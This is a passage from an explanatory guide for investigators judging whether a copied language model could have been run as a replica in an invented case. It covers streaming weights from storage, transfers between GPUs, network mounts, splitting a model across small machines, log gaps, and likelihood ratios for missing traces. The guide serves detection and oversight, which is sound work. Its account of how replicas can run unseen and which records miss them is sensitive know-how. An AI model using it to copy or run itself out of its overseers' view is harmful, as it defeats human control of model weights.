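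| Backups | The backup system's list of sets and restorations | A backup disk that someone read on another system |
| Partners' copies | The developer's delivery records and the partner's access logs | Copies that the partner made for its own use |
| Earlier leaks | Past security incidents, and searches of public and file-sharing sites | Private exchanges, and files that someone compressed or divided differently |

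The developer's own storage usually contains more than one usable version of the model. During training, developers save the weights at intervals so they can resume after a failure. A version saved shortly before the end of training may behave almost exactly like the finished model, even though none of their hashes match. There may also be a compressed version that costs less to run. An inventory that lists only the finished model's 24 shards would omit both.

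Partners' copies are harder to check because the developer may not be able to see them. In a court case between Anthropic and the US Department of War, two Anthropic officials declared that the company cannot access, alter or shut down Claude models once they are deployed, and the government did not rebut this (MINT Research, 2026). If a developer cannot reach a deployed model, its own logs may not record who reads the weights there, so the investigator has to ask whoever runs that system. Partners sometimes lose control of their copies. In January 2024, a compressed version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

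An earlier leak can put a restricted model in the same position as an open-weight one. Meta first gave LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about two weeks the weights were circulating on a file-sharing network. From then on, nobody could list everyone who had them. An investigator told that a model is private should therefore check whether that was still true when the nine days began.

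### Records that could exclude other sources

For the open-weight variant, the investigator can make a finding only about named machines and people. The investigator needs a list of every machine available to whoever made the copy, including rented ones, which bank and cloud billing records may reveal. Each machine also needs network logs showing that too little data arrived to contain the model. As with the missing shards, the threshold has to allow for compression, which puts it well below 30 GB here, and the logs have to go back further than the nine days. Even good records would support only a statement such as "no replica ran on these six machines", and would not justify the original report's sentence.

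For the private variant, the investigator can sometimes go further, since the number of sources is limited. This requires an inventory of every complete or nearly complete set of weights, and access records for each set since it was created. Security measures can shorten both. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and has reduced standing access to systems that hold model weights. The investigator then has fewer accounts and permitted destinations to check. These measures don't help with a copy that left before they took effect.

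Suppose that, in the invented case, the private model has no public relative and its developer finished training it 200 days before the disk image. The developer's inventory lists five sets of the weights: the main store, a backup, two groups of machines that serve customers, and one partner's copy. For the first four, the access logs cover all 200 days and show no unexplained reads. The partner keeps its logs for only 90 days, so it has none for the first 110 days. If the partner had the weights during that time, someone could have taken all 24 shards from it and had them ready when the nine days began. The investigator can exclude the first four sets as sources if their logs are accurate. The partner's copy remains a possible source until other evidence covers those 110 days, such as a delivery date showing that the partner received the weights after that period.

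## Can a model run on a machine that holds no copy of its files?

A machine can run a model without ever storing the model's files on its own disk. Cloud services and large computing clusters often keep checkpoints on storage servers that don't run the models themselves. The machines with GPUs read the weights over the network each time a model starts.

Two inferences from a disk image therefore fail: "there are no weights on this disk, so no model ran here" and "this server has no GPU, so nobody used the copy on it". The second is half of the argument in the invented report.

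### Loading from object storage

vLLM and SGLang, another widely used inference engine, can both read weights directly from object storage such as Amazon S3, Google Cloud Storage or Azure Blob Storage. The user gives the engine a storage address, for example `s3://my-bucket/models/llama-3-8b/`, instead of a folder or a model name. vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* and SGLang's *Loading Models from Object Storage* document the procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

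1. The engine saves the configuration file and the tokenizer to a folder on the local disk.
2. It finds the weight files at the storage address and reads them over the network, several streams at a time, into a buffer in ordinary memory.
3. As blocks of weights arrive, it moves them from the buffer into GPU memory.
4. Once all the weights are in place, the model can answer requests.

The weights are never written to disk as files. vLLM's code automatically downloads a model to local disk only when given its name on a download site, and goes straight to the reading step when given an object-storage address. The buffer can be much smaller than the model. One of vLLM's examples limits it to 5 GiB (5.4 GB), so the invented model's 120 GB could pass through a machine with little ordinary memory, provided its GPUs could hold the whole model. Fragments might still reach the disk if the operating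 system ran short of memory and moved some of its contents there, so an investigator should also search the part of the disk used for this.

### A folder with everything except the weights

This kind of load can leave a folder that looks like an abandoned copy. vLLM's code for the first step fetches files ending in `.json`, `.py` or `.model` and skips the weight files. The index file of a sharded checkpoint normally ends in `.json`, so the code fetches that too. The folder then holds a configuration file, a tokenizer and an index that lists 24 shards, but none of the shards. A successful load could leave this folder, though an investigator might reasonably think that someone started to copy the model and gave up before the large files.

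The folder's name can help tell these apart. vLLM puts the small files in a subfolder of `model_streamer` and names that subfolder with the first eight characters of the storage address's SHA-256 hash. The hash can't be reversed, but an investigator can hash each address the machine might have used and compare the results. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion names, so an accidental match with a short list of addresses is very unlikely. The code hashes the address exactly as the user typed it, so the investigator should try each one with and without a final slash.

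vLLM's *Environment Variables* shows that the engine does not delete this folder by default, so it normally survives the load. It is good evidence that someone pointed vLLM at that address. It doesn't prove that the weights followed, because vLLM fetches the small files first and the load may have failed after that. The storage service's access log for the next few minutes could settle the question.

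### How long such a load takes

Companies that sell the storage, the hardware or the computing time have published most of the available load times. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which develops the streaming software that both engines use, tested it with a 15 GB model. Microsoft's *Eliminate LLM Cold starts* (2026) reports tests on a machine with eight GPUs and a network link of 80 gigabits per second. *How to Cut Hugging Face Model Load Time*, by the GPU rental company Voltage Park, describes a customer's much slower load from network-attached storage.

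| Measured by | Model | Weights read from | Load time | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 15 GB | Amazon S3 | 4.88 seconds | Undated |
| NVIDIA | 15 GB | Faster SSD | 7.53 seconds | Undated |
| NVIDIA | 15 GB | Slower SSD | 14.34 seconds | Undated |
| Microsoft | 16 GB | Azure Blob Storage | 3.61 seconds | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | 65 GB | Azure Blob Storage | 12.76 seconds | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | 250 GB | Azure Blob Storage | 37.14 seconds | May 2026 |
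| Voltage Park | 30 billion parameters | Network-attached storage, before tuning | Nearly 18 minutes | Undated |

The fast results are close to a best case because NVIDIA and Microsoft both kept the storage in the same region as the computing machine. They also leave out some of the start-up time. In NVIDIA's test with weights from S3, vLLM needed 23.18 seconds in total before it could take requests. Microsoft reports a steady 80 gigabits per second, but 250 GB in 37.14 seconds averages about 54, possibly because the engine spent some of that time on other steps.

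In NVIDIA's test, reading from S3 was faster than reading from either SSD. NVIDIA describes the SSDs as local, but both are types of Amazon's Elastic Block Store, the kind of network storage that cloud machines often use as a disk.

Loading time can be calculated from file size and network speed, without relying on any vendor's timings. Schuurman and Kaufman, in *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer*, describe streaming a 141 GB Llama model from Google's object storage. That is 1,128 gigabits, which takes about 113 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. The invented model's 120 GB would take 96 seconds at that speed. Even the load in Voltage Park's slow case could be repeated hundreds of times in nine days. Loading speed therefore can't rule out this route, but the investigator can use it to work out how brief an event to look for in the logs.

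### Weights from another machine's GPU memory

A new instance can also get its weights from one that is already running, without reading the stored files. LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) describes how SGLang does this over a fast connection between the GPUs of two machines. For DeepSeek-R1, the method cut loading time from several minutes to seconds and saved about 600 GB of storage on the new machine. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes a similar system for vLLM and SGLang that transferred the 806 GiB (865 GB) DeepSeek-V4 Pro in under 10 seconds. The first instance reads the weights from storage, and later ones can copy them from it or from one another.

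A new instance can copy a model from a running instance's GPU memory, so a storage log that shows a single load is compatible with many replicas. For a private model, checking who read the developer's files is also not enough, because this kind of transfer doesn't touch them. Fewer machines can receive a model this way than by download, since the instances must have compatible software and a fast enough connection, usually inside one cluster. The transfer also leaves its own records. In SGLang's method, the new instance sends a web request to the running one, and ModelExpress can keep a register of available sources in a database.

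### Remote folders that look local

A network file system makes a folder on one machine appear as an ordinary folder on another. An administrator attaches, or "mounts", the remote folder at some point in the local directory tree, and programs then open its files by path as if they were on the local disk.

NVIDIA's *Model Caching* recommends that small clusters download the model once to a shared volume, which every computing machine mounts where its software expects the Hugging Face download cache. An engine on any of those machines then reads the files as if they were in its own cache. But an image of that machine's disk doesn't include the mounted files, and may show only an empty folder where the volume was mounted.

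vLLM treats this arrangement as routine. It detects NFS, a common network file system, by itself, and by default it reads the checkpoint ahead into ordinary memory if the files fit within 90% of what is available. For the invented model, that means at least 133 GB. This temporary copy in memory disappears when the machine restarts.

Some file systems also spread a single file over several storage devices. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* advises administrators to set this up on Lustre, a file system used in large clusters, before they download a model. An image of one storage server might then contain pieces of all 24 shards but no complete shard, while every machine that mounted the file system could read 24 complete files. An investigator should find out whether the disk was part of a larger system before calling the files damaged.

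### When the copy was only a stopping point

The copy an investigator finds may have been made so that the model could be uploaded elsewhere. In Microsoft's instructions for its storage service, the user downloads a model from Hugging Face to a local folder, uploads the folder to Azure, and then starts the inference engine with the Azure address. The first machine needs neither a GPU nor an inference engine, and the model can run without that machine's copy once the upload has finished.

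Files on a rented machine may be copied to another machine without passing through the first server's network connection. Cloud providers let customers take a snapshot of a virtual disk, make a new disk from it, and attach that disk to another machine. The provider does the copying inside its own storage system, so the first server's logs and traffic records would show nothing unusual. Investigators would need to check the provider's record of snapshots and attached disks.

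### The storage server in the invented case

A second machine could have read all 24 shards through a mounted folder on day two, before someone deleted three, without ever storing any of the weights on its own disk.

The server could also have had only 21 shards from the start. Suppose the second machine had the other three on its own disk, in a folder with links to the 21 on the server. The engine opens each file by name and follows the links. The second machine would have held 15 GB and the server 105 GB, so neither disk would have had a complete checkpoint, but the second machine would still have run a complete replica. At 10 gigabits per second, the 105 GB would have crossed the network in 84 seconds.

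The configuration in the storage server's image lists any folders the server shared and may name the machines allowed to mount them. File systems can also record when a program last read each file. If all 21 shards have last-access times within a few minutes of each other, well after they arrived, some program read the whole set. That could have been an inference engine, but a backup or a virus scan would leave the same pattern. Many storage servers don't update these times, so the investigator has to check the settings before concluding that nobody read the files.

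Compiled code would be stronger evidence that a model had been run. When vLLM starts on a GPU, it normally compiles small programs for that model and hardware, and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the source files and binaries that result. NVIDIA's guide shows how to keep them on a second shared volume. If the storage server in the invented case held such files for a model of this design, a machine with a GPU had very probably run such a model, even though the server couldn't. The files wouldn't identify that machine, since ModelExpress can pass them from one replica to another. Finding no compiled files would be much weaker evidence that no machine had run the model, because some of AWS's quick-start guides run vLLM in a mode that skips compilation.

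### Records of reading and computing

Most of the records that could exclude this route are not on the storage server.

| Record | Location | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage access logs | The storage owner's account, or the server itself | Which address read which file, and when | Whether the reader loaded the weights or only copied them |
| Mount records | System logs and settings on both machines, and the cluster's deployment files | Which machines attached the folder | Which files they read |
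| Credentials issued | The cloud provider's or organisation's identity service | Who had permission to read the files, and for how long | Use of a stolen key by someone else |
| Network flow records | Routers, firewalls and the cloud provider | How much data went to which machine | The content, and traffic on separate networks between GPUs |
| Snapshots and attached disks | The cloud provider's management log | Copies of a whole virtual disk | Copies of single files |
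| GPU use | Cluster schedulers, monitoring systems and cloud bills | When GPUs with enough memory were busy | Which model they ran, and runs on ordinary processors |

The investigator first needs a list of machines that could reach the server, and then the GPU records of each. Credentials can shorten the list, but searching a machine's disk for keys is not enough. Schuurman and Kaufman point out that on Google's service the streaming software can use an identity that the cluster provides, so nobody has to store a key on the machine. The identity service's log is therefore the better record.

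Access logs for object storage need particular care because the customer may not have switched them on. On Amazon S3, two kinds of log can record reads. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* describes the first, which has one record per request, and its example includes the requester's network address. AWS delivers these logs on a "best-effort basis" and does not guarantee that they are complete. The second is CloudTrail, which records activity across an AWS account. According to AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects*, it logs reads of stored files only if the customer has configured it to.

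CloudTrail also has an event history page, which covers the past 90 days but, according to AWS, shows only management events, such as changes to settings. An investigator who searches it for reads will find none, even if someone read the files. Server access logs are much more useful if someone turned them on before the reads took place. Loading the invented model involves at least 24 reads of large files, so one lost record would not hide it, although the loss of a whole batch could.

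### Gaps in the logs

To exclude this route, the investigator needs records that cover all nine days, since even a short gap leaves it open. Suppose the organisation in the invented case keeps network flow records for seven days. If the investigator secures them on day nine, when the disk image is made, the records go back to day two. If the investigator asks three days later, they go back only to day five. Before starting work on the disk, an investigator should therefore ask every holder of logs to preserve them.

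Records for seven of the nine days rule out a load only on those seven days, so they don't show that a load was impossible. The remaining two days could have held more than a thousand loads of 96 seconds each. The records can still support a claim that a load was improbable, particularly if there is some reason to think that it would have come later rather than sooner.

Other records can sometimes cover the period that the flow records miss. Loading this copy over the network requires readable files, permission to read them, a connection between the machines and enough memory at the other end, all at the same time. If the investigator can show that one of these was missing throughout a given hour, nobody loaded the copy that way in that hour. The missing requirement can differ from hour to hour. For example, the firewall's history might show that the server could not exchange data with any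 other machine until day two, when the flow records begin. If no record covers the time before that, the investigator can conclude only that nobody loaded this copy over the network from day two onwards.

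## Can several machines run a model that none of them could run alone?

A model loaded over a network has to fit in memory at the receiving end. Whether it fits depends on how the weights were stored and on the combined memory of every machine that could share the work. An investigator with a list of connected machines therefore can't rule out a small one just because it couldn't run the model alone.

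### How much memory a model needs

The usual estimate is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

For the invented model, the weights alone come to 120 GB at 16 bits and 30 GB at 4 bits.

Working memory mainly holds a record of the text so far, so it grows with the length of that text. *Run distributed llama.cpp inference on AWS Graviton4*, a tutorial by Bhusari and Stech from the chip designer Arm, gives an example with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. In the example's log, the record has room for 4,096 tokens, the word-pieces in which a model reads and writes. Each layer stores 2,048 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, so the record takes 80 × 2,048 × 2 × 4,096 bytes, or 1.3 GB. Temporary results take up about the same amount. At the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the record alone would fill 43 GB, so someone short of memory would choose a lower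 limit.

The 30 GB figure for 4 bits is slightly too low. In the simplest 4-bit format of llama.cpp, an inference engine for ordinary computers, 32 neighbouring weights share a scale *s*, and each weight is stored as a whole number *q* between −8 and 7. The engine then uses *s* × *q* in place of the original weight. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is stored as 3 and used as 0.03. The scales also take up space, and some blocks keep a higher precision, so the file in Arm's log averages 4.53 bits per weight. At that average, the invented model would take up 34 GB, slightly too much for a machine with 32 GB of memory.

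Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, measured how this rounding affects performance by converting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 13 reduced formats and testing each on five benchmarks, including the GSM8K mathematics problems. The sizes below come from applying Kurt's percentages to the invented model.

| Format | Size of the invented model | Average of five tests | GSM8K | Tokens per second, no GPU |
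|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 120 GB | 69.5 | 77.6 | 2.8 |
| 8 bits (Q8_0) | 64 GB | 69.4 | 77.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 bits (Q5_0) | 42 GB | 69.9 | 79.1 | 6.7 |
| 4 bits (Q4_K_S) | 35 GB | 69.2 | 77.3 | 4.7 |
| 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 27 GB | 65.5 | 68.3 | 9.9 |

Kurt warns that the small gain at 5 bits may be noise. The loss at 4 bits is also tiny here, but *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports substantial drops on most tasks for several other 4-bit methods, and little loss at 8 bits. Larger models generally lost less performance at low precision, which suggests that a 60-billion-parameter model would lose less than these small ones.

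So a single 32 GB machine could hold the whole invented model at 3 bits, with some loss of quality. An investigator who runs out of memory while making the 3-bit version has not shown that the machine couldn't hold it, because converting a model can take more memory than running it. In *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets*, Berenbaum and Venkatachalam (2026) ran out of memory when they tried to convert a 70-billion-parameter model in one piece on a machine with 133 GB, but succeeded when they converted it in four parts.

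### Slow is not impossible

All the speeds in Kurt's table come from a server with two ordinary processors, 96 cores in total. llama.cpp has run models without a GPU from the start. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), Georgi Gerganov began it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors and system memory. The popular desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio build on llama.cpp.

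If the memory is still too small, the engine can read weights from disk, but this is slower. A model without separate experts (explained below) uses nearly all its weights for every token. If the engine has to read all 120 GB of the invented model from a disk that delivers 2 GB per second, it produces one token a minute. That is too slow for conversation, but in nine days the engine would produce almost 13,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 words. At 4 bits, the same disk would allow a token every 17 seconds.

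An investigator can fairly say that hardly anyone would put up with this. That supports only the claim that the model is unlikely to have been run this way, and the support is weak if the person had a single important question to ask.

*Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that servers in different places, each with only a few gigabytes of GPU memory, can together run a model much faster than a single machine that keeps the model's weights on slower storage.

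### Three ways to divide a model

**By layers.** Each machine holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its result to the next machine. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism.

A model can be split within its layers, so that each machine holds a slice of the large blocks in every layer and computes part of the result. The machines have to combine their parts before the model can continue, usually more than once per layer, so this method needs fast connections. An investigator may find every layer on every machine, but with blocks narrower than the configuration file specifies.

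In some models, each layer contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small selecting block picks a few of them for each token. Such a model can be split by putting different experts on different machines.

Division by layers is the easiest to follow. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam used it to run Llama 3.1 70B on four Intel PCs, none of which, they write, could hold the model. The 4-bit version took up about 36 GB, and each PC held 20 of the 80 layers. One token of output came about like this:

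1. The first PC converted the latest token into a list of numbers and ran it through layers 1 to 20. In a model of this size the list has 8,192 numbers.
2. It sent the new list to the second PC, which ran layers 21 to 40 and sent its own result to the third.
3. The third PC did the same with layers 41 to 60.
4. The fourth PC ran layers 61 to 80 and the output layer, which gives a score to each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. It picked the token with the highest score.
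5. That token went back along the chain to the first PC, which added it to the text and began again.

Each PC kept the record of earlier text for its own layers, so the earlier tokens did not have to cross the network again. The group produced 1.74 tokens per second. This rose to 5.42 when a small draft model on the first PC predicted several tokens ahead and the large model checked them in one pass. The PCs could communicate only through a relay server, which slowed them down.

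Researchers have divided models this way for several years. In 2022, an early system called Petals ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on volunteers' GPUs across the internet at about one token per second. The total can therefore include machines that belong to strangers.

### What llama.cpp leaves on each machine

llama.cpp has a remote mode that divides a model between a main machine and one or more workers. Each worker runs a small program, `rpc-server`, which offers its GPU to the main machine. If it has no GPU, the program offers the ordinary processor instead. By default, llama.cpp distributes the weights and the record of earlier text over all local and remote devices in proportion to their available memory, though the user can set other shares.

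Only the main machine needs access to the model file. The workers receive their weights over the network and normally keep them only in memory, so a worker that computed half of every answer may have no trace of the model on its disk. A worker started with the `-c` option stores large blocks of weights in a local cache, by default `.cache/llama.cpp/rpc` in the user's home directory. The environment variable `LLAMA_CACHE` can change this location. An investigator should look for this cache on machines that hold no recognisable checkpoint.

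Arm's *Convert model to GGUF and quantize* describes running a 40 GB model file on three rented machines, each with 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory. None of them could have held the file in memory alone. According to the log, one worker held 19.7 GB of the weights, the other held 19.6 GB, and the main machine held only 0.6 GB. The model took about eight minutes to load and then generated text at 1.75 tokens per second.

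This could easily mislead an investigator, because the only machine with the file did little of the computing. Two other machines did most of it without needing to store the file.

Mesh LLM, an open-source program built on a modified llama.cpp, runs a model on one machine if it fits there. Otherwise, it divides the layers among several machines, and each one reads its own layers from its own disk. According to the developers, reading from local disks cut the loading time of one model from 111 seconds to 5. An examiner can therefore find the weights on the machines' disks, but loading them causes almost no network traffic.

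For mixture-of-experts models, Mesh LLM gives each machine the shared parts of the model, a core of the most-used experts and some of the remaining ones. Each machine then answers whole requests by itself, without exchanging data with the others during the computation. Strictly, each machine is running a reduced model, so it is a replica only in a looser sense. An investigator looking for one complete checkpoint, or for machines exchanging data, would find neither.

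### A trillion parameters on four desktop machines

The largest of these examples is from the chipmaker AMD, whose *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (February 2026) describes running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on four desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. The computers used llama.cpp's remote mode over an ordinary Ethernet network at 5 gigabits per second.

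At 16 bits per weight, the model would have filled about 2,000 GB. AMD used a compressed version of 375 GB, which averages 3 bits per weight. The standard settings let each computer's built-in GPU use at most 96 GB, or 384 GB in total, which left very little working memory. AMD changed a system setting to raise the limit to 120 GB per machine, or 480 GB in total. The machines together then generated 8.8 to 9.5 tokens per second, but they were slow to start on long prompts, taking four minutes to produce the first token after a prompt of 16,384 tokens.

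AMD sells the processors in these machines and ran the test itself. It published no measurements of answer quality, and the 3-bit version may give worse answers than the original. The speed doesn't carry over to the invented model, because Kimi K2.5 uses only a few of its experts for each token, while a model without experts uses nearly all its weights. But for the question of memory, it is enough that the model ran, and other people have reported similar results. In *(sparkrun) Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks over llama.cpp RPC*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user describes running a 397-billion-parameter model on four small NVIDIA machines. In *Prima.cpp*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 70-billion-parameter model on four home devices whose combined memory was too small for it, so their software read some weights from disk during the computation.

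| Who ran it | Model | Machines | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | Three servers with 32 GB each, no GPU | 1.75 |
| Li and colleagues | 70 billion | Four home devices on Wi-Fi | About 1.5 |
| Berenbaum and Venkatachalam | 70 billion, 4 bits | Four Intel PCs | 1.74, or 5.42 with a draft model |
| NVIDIA forum user | 397 billion, 6 bits | Four small NVIDIA machines | 4.5 to 5.1 |
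| AMD | About 1 trillion, 3 bits | Four desktops with 128 GB each | 8.8 to 9.5 |

These set-ups can be troublesome. llama.cpp's documentation calls the remote mode a fragile and insecure proof of concept, and the NVIDIA forum user lost the main machine and one worker after raising a test setting to 65,535. *Cascadia* (2026) notes that AMD's arrangement must be configured by hand and does not discover machines automatically. These problems make it less likely that an untrained person ran a model this way, but they matter less now that Mesh LLM finds other machines and divides the model by itself.

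### Five machines that fail every test separately

Suppose the investigator in the invented case also finds five office computers on the same network as the storage server. Each has 32 GB of memory and no GPU. Four hold five shards each, and the fifth holds the remaining four shards.

| Test | One machine | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Shards present | 4 or 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Weights on disk | 20 or 25 GB | 120 GB |
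| Memory | 32 GB | 160 GB |
| First layer and output layer | One of them at most | Both |
| Can it run the complete model at 16 bits? | No, alone | Yes, with suitable software |

Five examiners could each receive one computer and correctly report that it held part of a model too large for that computer's memory. Anyone who concluded from the five reports together that the model could not have run would be wrong.

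The machines have enough memory. Each holds at most 25 GB of weights and needs about 1 GB of working memory for a text of 4,096 tokens, which leaves about 6 GB for the operating system. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's system gives each machine only its own part of the model. In llama.cpp's standard remote mode, the main machine would instead have to read all 24 shards, which it could do through folders mounted from the other four machines.

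Some shards end partway through a layer. If the model has 80 layers of 1.5 GB, the first machine's 25 GB contains 16 whole layers and two-thirds of the next. Three layers are split between two machines in this way. For each one, either one machine would have to fetch the part it lacks, about 0.5 GB, or the two would have to share the layer's computation.

We can estimate the speed from Kurt's 16-bit test, which ran a 16 GB model at 2.83 tokens per second. The processors therefore read about 45 GB of weights per second. At that rate, 120 GB would take 2.6 seconds per token. Five machines would be no faster than one large one, because only one works at a time. A 300-token answer would take about 13 minutes.

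An investigator should therefore first establish which machines could connect to one another, then add up their shards and their memory. Too little total memory doesn't prove that the model couldn't have run, because someone could have compressed it or kept part of it on disk. But they would have had to do one of these, and the investigator can look for signs of that, such as a compressed version of the file.

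### Why a quiet network doesn't exclude it

A model split across several machines produces very little traffic between them when each already has its weights, though people often expect a lot. If each machine passes 8,192 values of 2 bytes to the next for every token, that is 16,384 bytes (about 16 KB). Five machines have four such transfers, so each token takes about 66 KB and a 300-token answer about 20 MB. Each token of the prompt adds another 66 KB.

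Some software sends 4 bytes per value, which doubles the volume. If the last machine returns the scores for the whole vocabulary instead of the chosen token, that adds about 500 KB per token, or 150 MB for the same answer. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam found that, on the slow relay connection, two machines running a smaller model produced 2.8 tokens per second when the last machine returned full scores and 22.9 when it returned only the best token and its probability, about 8 bytes.

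A log showing 200 MB of traffic among the five computers over nine days would be good evidence that no missing 5 GB shard arrived over the network in that time. But 200 MB would still be enough for the computers to generate about ten 300-token answers together, so the investigator needs one traffic threshold for whether a shard arrived and another for whether the model ran.

Distributing the weights can create heavy network traffic. In Arm's example, the main machine sent about 39 GB to the two workers before the first token appeared. If one of the five computers sent the others their shares of the invented model at 16 bits, 96 GB would cross the network. With llama.cpp this happens at every load unless the workers have caches, so repeated bursts of this size would be a strong sign that someone was using the remote mode. The absence of such bursts is weaker evidence that nobody was using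 it, because the weights may already have been on the machines' disks, as with Mesh LLM, or may have been sent before the logs begin.

### Connection and process records

Because traffic volume is such weak evidence, the investigator has to look at which machines connected, when and for how long. In Berenbaum and Venkatachalam's system, each machine opens one connection to the next and keeps it open for the whole session, so a complete record for five computers might show only four connections, each lasting hours. Traffic between computers on the same office network usually doesn't pass through the firewall, so the investigator needs records from the network switch or from the computers themselves.

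Searching for one port number isn't enough, because Arm's example uses port 50052, AMD's uses 50053, and the user can choose any other. The traffic may also bypass the ordinary network records. A guide to llama_cpp_ex, a package built on llama.cpp, describes the remote mode running over RDMA, which lets network hardware move data directly between the memories of two machines. Office computers rarely have this hardware, but machines in a data centre often do, so the investigator should check for it before relying on records of ordinary connections.

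Process records show which programs ran, but the names change between versions. To start a worker, AMD's February guide uses `rpc-server`, while AMD's *Clustering Two Ryzen™ AI Halos with RPC* uses `ggml-rpc-server`. Records that include the full command line are much more useful. The command that starts the model on the main machine lists the addresses of all the workers after the option `--rpc`, as Arm explains, so one surviving line could identify the whole group. The engine's log, if someone saved it, also lists each worker's address and how many megabytes of weights that worker received. On machines with Mesh LLM, the command `mesh-llm models installed` shows when the program last used each model.

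To rule out this route, the investigator needs either connection records or process records that are complete for all nine days. Connection records would suffice if they showed that no group of machines with enough combined memory to run the model exchanged data over any kind of link. Process records would suffice if they showed that no inference engine ran on any machine in the connected group. Process records from the storage server alone would not be enough, because the server could have supplied shards to engines on other machines.

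Ruling out one machine that the others needed can be enough to show that the group could not have run the model. In the five-computer example, suppose the fifth machine was off throughout the nine days and nobody had another copy of its four shards. The other four machines could not then have run the complete model with any software. The fifth machine's system log may show when it was on. Ruling out another copy of the shards is harder, and for an open-weight model it is practically impossible.

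## How much does an absence of traces count against the model having run?

Complete records are rare, so an investigator usually has to decide how much it means to search several machines and find no sign that anyone loaded the model. In *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, Thompson and Scurich (2018) call the failure to find a trace after looking for it "negative forensic evidence". They warn that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which people often use to dismiss such results, can mislead in forensic science.

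Missing traces count against the model having run only to the extent that running it would have left traces where the investigator looked. For example, an empty log is strong evidence if the inference engine records every load, but no evidence if it doesn't record loads.

### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio expresses how many times more probable a finding is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Here the finding is that the search turned up no trace, and the hypotheses are that the model did not run and that it did. The ratio follows in three steps:

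1. Let *d* be the probability that running the model leaves a trace that the investigator recovers. If the model ran, the probability of finding no trace is 1 − *d*.
2. Assume that nothing else produces such a trace. If the model did not run, the probability of finding no trace is then 1.
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *d*) in favour of "not run".

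With *d* = 0.95, the ratio is 1/0.05, or 20 to 1. With *d* = 0, the ratio is 1 to 1, so the investigator has learned nothing, however long the search took.

| *d* | Likelihood ratio for "not run" | Chance that it ran, if the chance was 50% before the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |

The odds against the model having run are the ratio multiplied by the odds before the search, so a ratio of 20 means 20 to 1 only if the odds were even beforehand. If other evidence, such as a message boasting about the model, had already made it 75% likely that someone ran it, the odds against it having run were 1 to 3. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 3, which still leaves a 13% chance that it ran.

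*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) observes that many texts explain how an expert should calculate a likelihood ratio, but few explain how the recipient should use it. A reader who is given only a likelihood ratio of 20 may well take it for a 95% chance that the model never ran. An investigator can prevent this by working out the probability for two or three different priors, as in the example above.

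The assumption in step 2 fails if ordinary activity leaves the same trace. On a machine that runs other models every day, busy GPUs and compiled code are normal whether or not anyone ran the copied model. If *f* is the probability that such a trace appears anyway, the ratio becomes (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). With *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.9, it drops from 20 to 2. For a trace specific to the copied model, such as its file hash in a log, *f* is close to zero, so the trace's absence counts for more.

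### Estimating *d*

An investigator recovers a trace only if the software created it, it survived until the examination, it was on a device the investigator searched, and the investigator recognised it. Suppose the probabilities of these four steps, each given the ones before, are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.98. Each is high, but their product is 0.67, so finding no trace gives a likelihood ratio of only about 3 in favour of the model never having run.

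The right value of *d* also depends on the claim being tested. In the invented case, the investigator finds no trace of an inference engine on the storage server. If running a model on that server would have left a trace with probability 0.95, finding none favours "nobody ran it on this server" by 20 to 1. It is much weaker evidence against a replica having run anywhere, because many ways of running one would have left nothing on the server.

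The table gives invented figures for three such routes. The second column divides up the possibilities on the assumption that a replica did run.

| Where the replica ran | Share of the probability | Chance of a trace on the storage server |
|---|---|---|
| On the storage server | 10% | 0.95 |
| On a second machine that read the shards over the network | 40% | 0.2 |
| Elsewhere, from another copy of the weights | 50% | 0 |

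The overall *d* is the weighted average, 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.175, and the ratio is 1.2. Searching the server's disk more thoroughly would hardly help, because the ratio would still be 1.2 even if the first figure rose from 0.95 to 1. If the investigator instead searched the second machine and raised the middle figure to 0.9, the ratio would rise to 1.8. That is still weak evidence, because if the model ran, there is a 50% chance that it ran on machines the investigator has not searched.

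### What examiners have recovered from disks

Two studies give some idea of *d* for programs that people use to run models on their own computers. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on virtual machines running Windows 11 and Ubuntu Linux 24.04. For each of the six combinations of program and operating system, Murtuza entered ten scripted prompts, some containing unique keywords to search for later, shut the machine down normally and searched an image of its disk.

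| Program | Prompts recovered from the disk | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| LM Studio | All ten, with the model's answers | None in this test |
| Ollama | All those typed at the command line | The history file has no answers, and no prompts that other programs sent through Ollama's interface |
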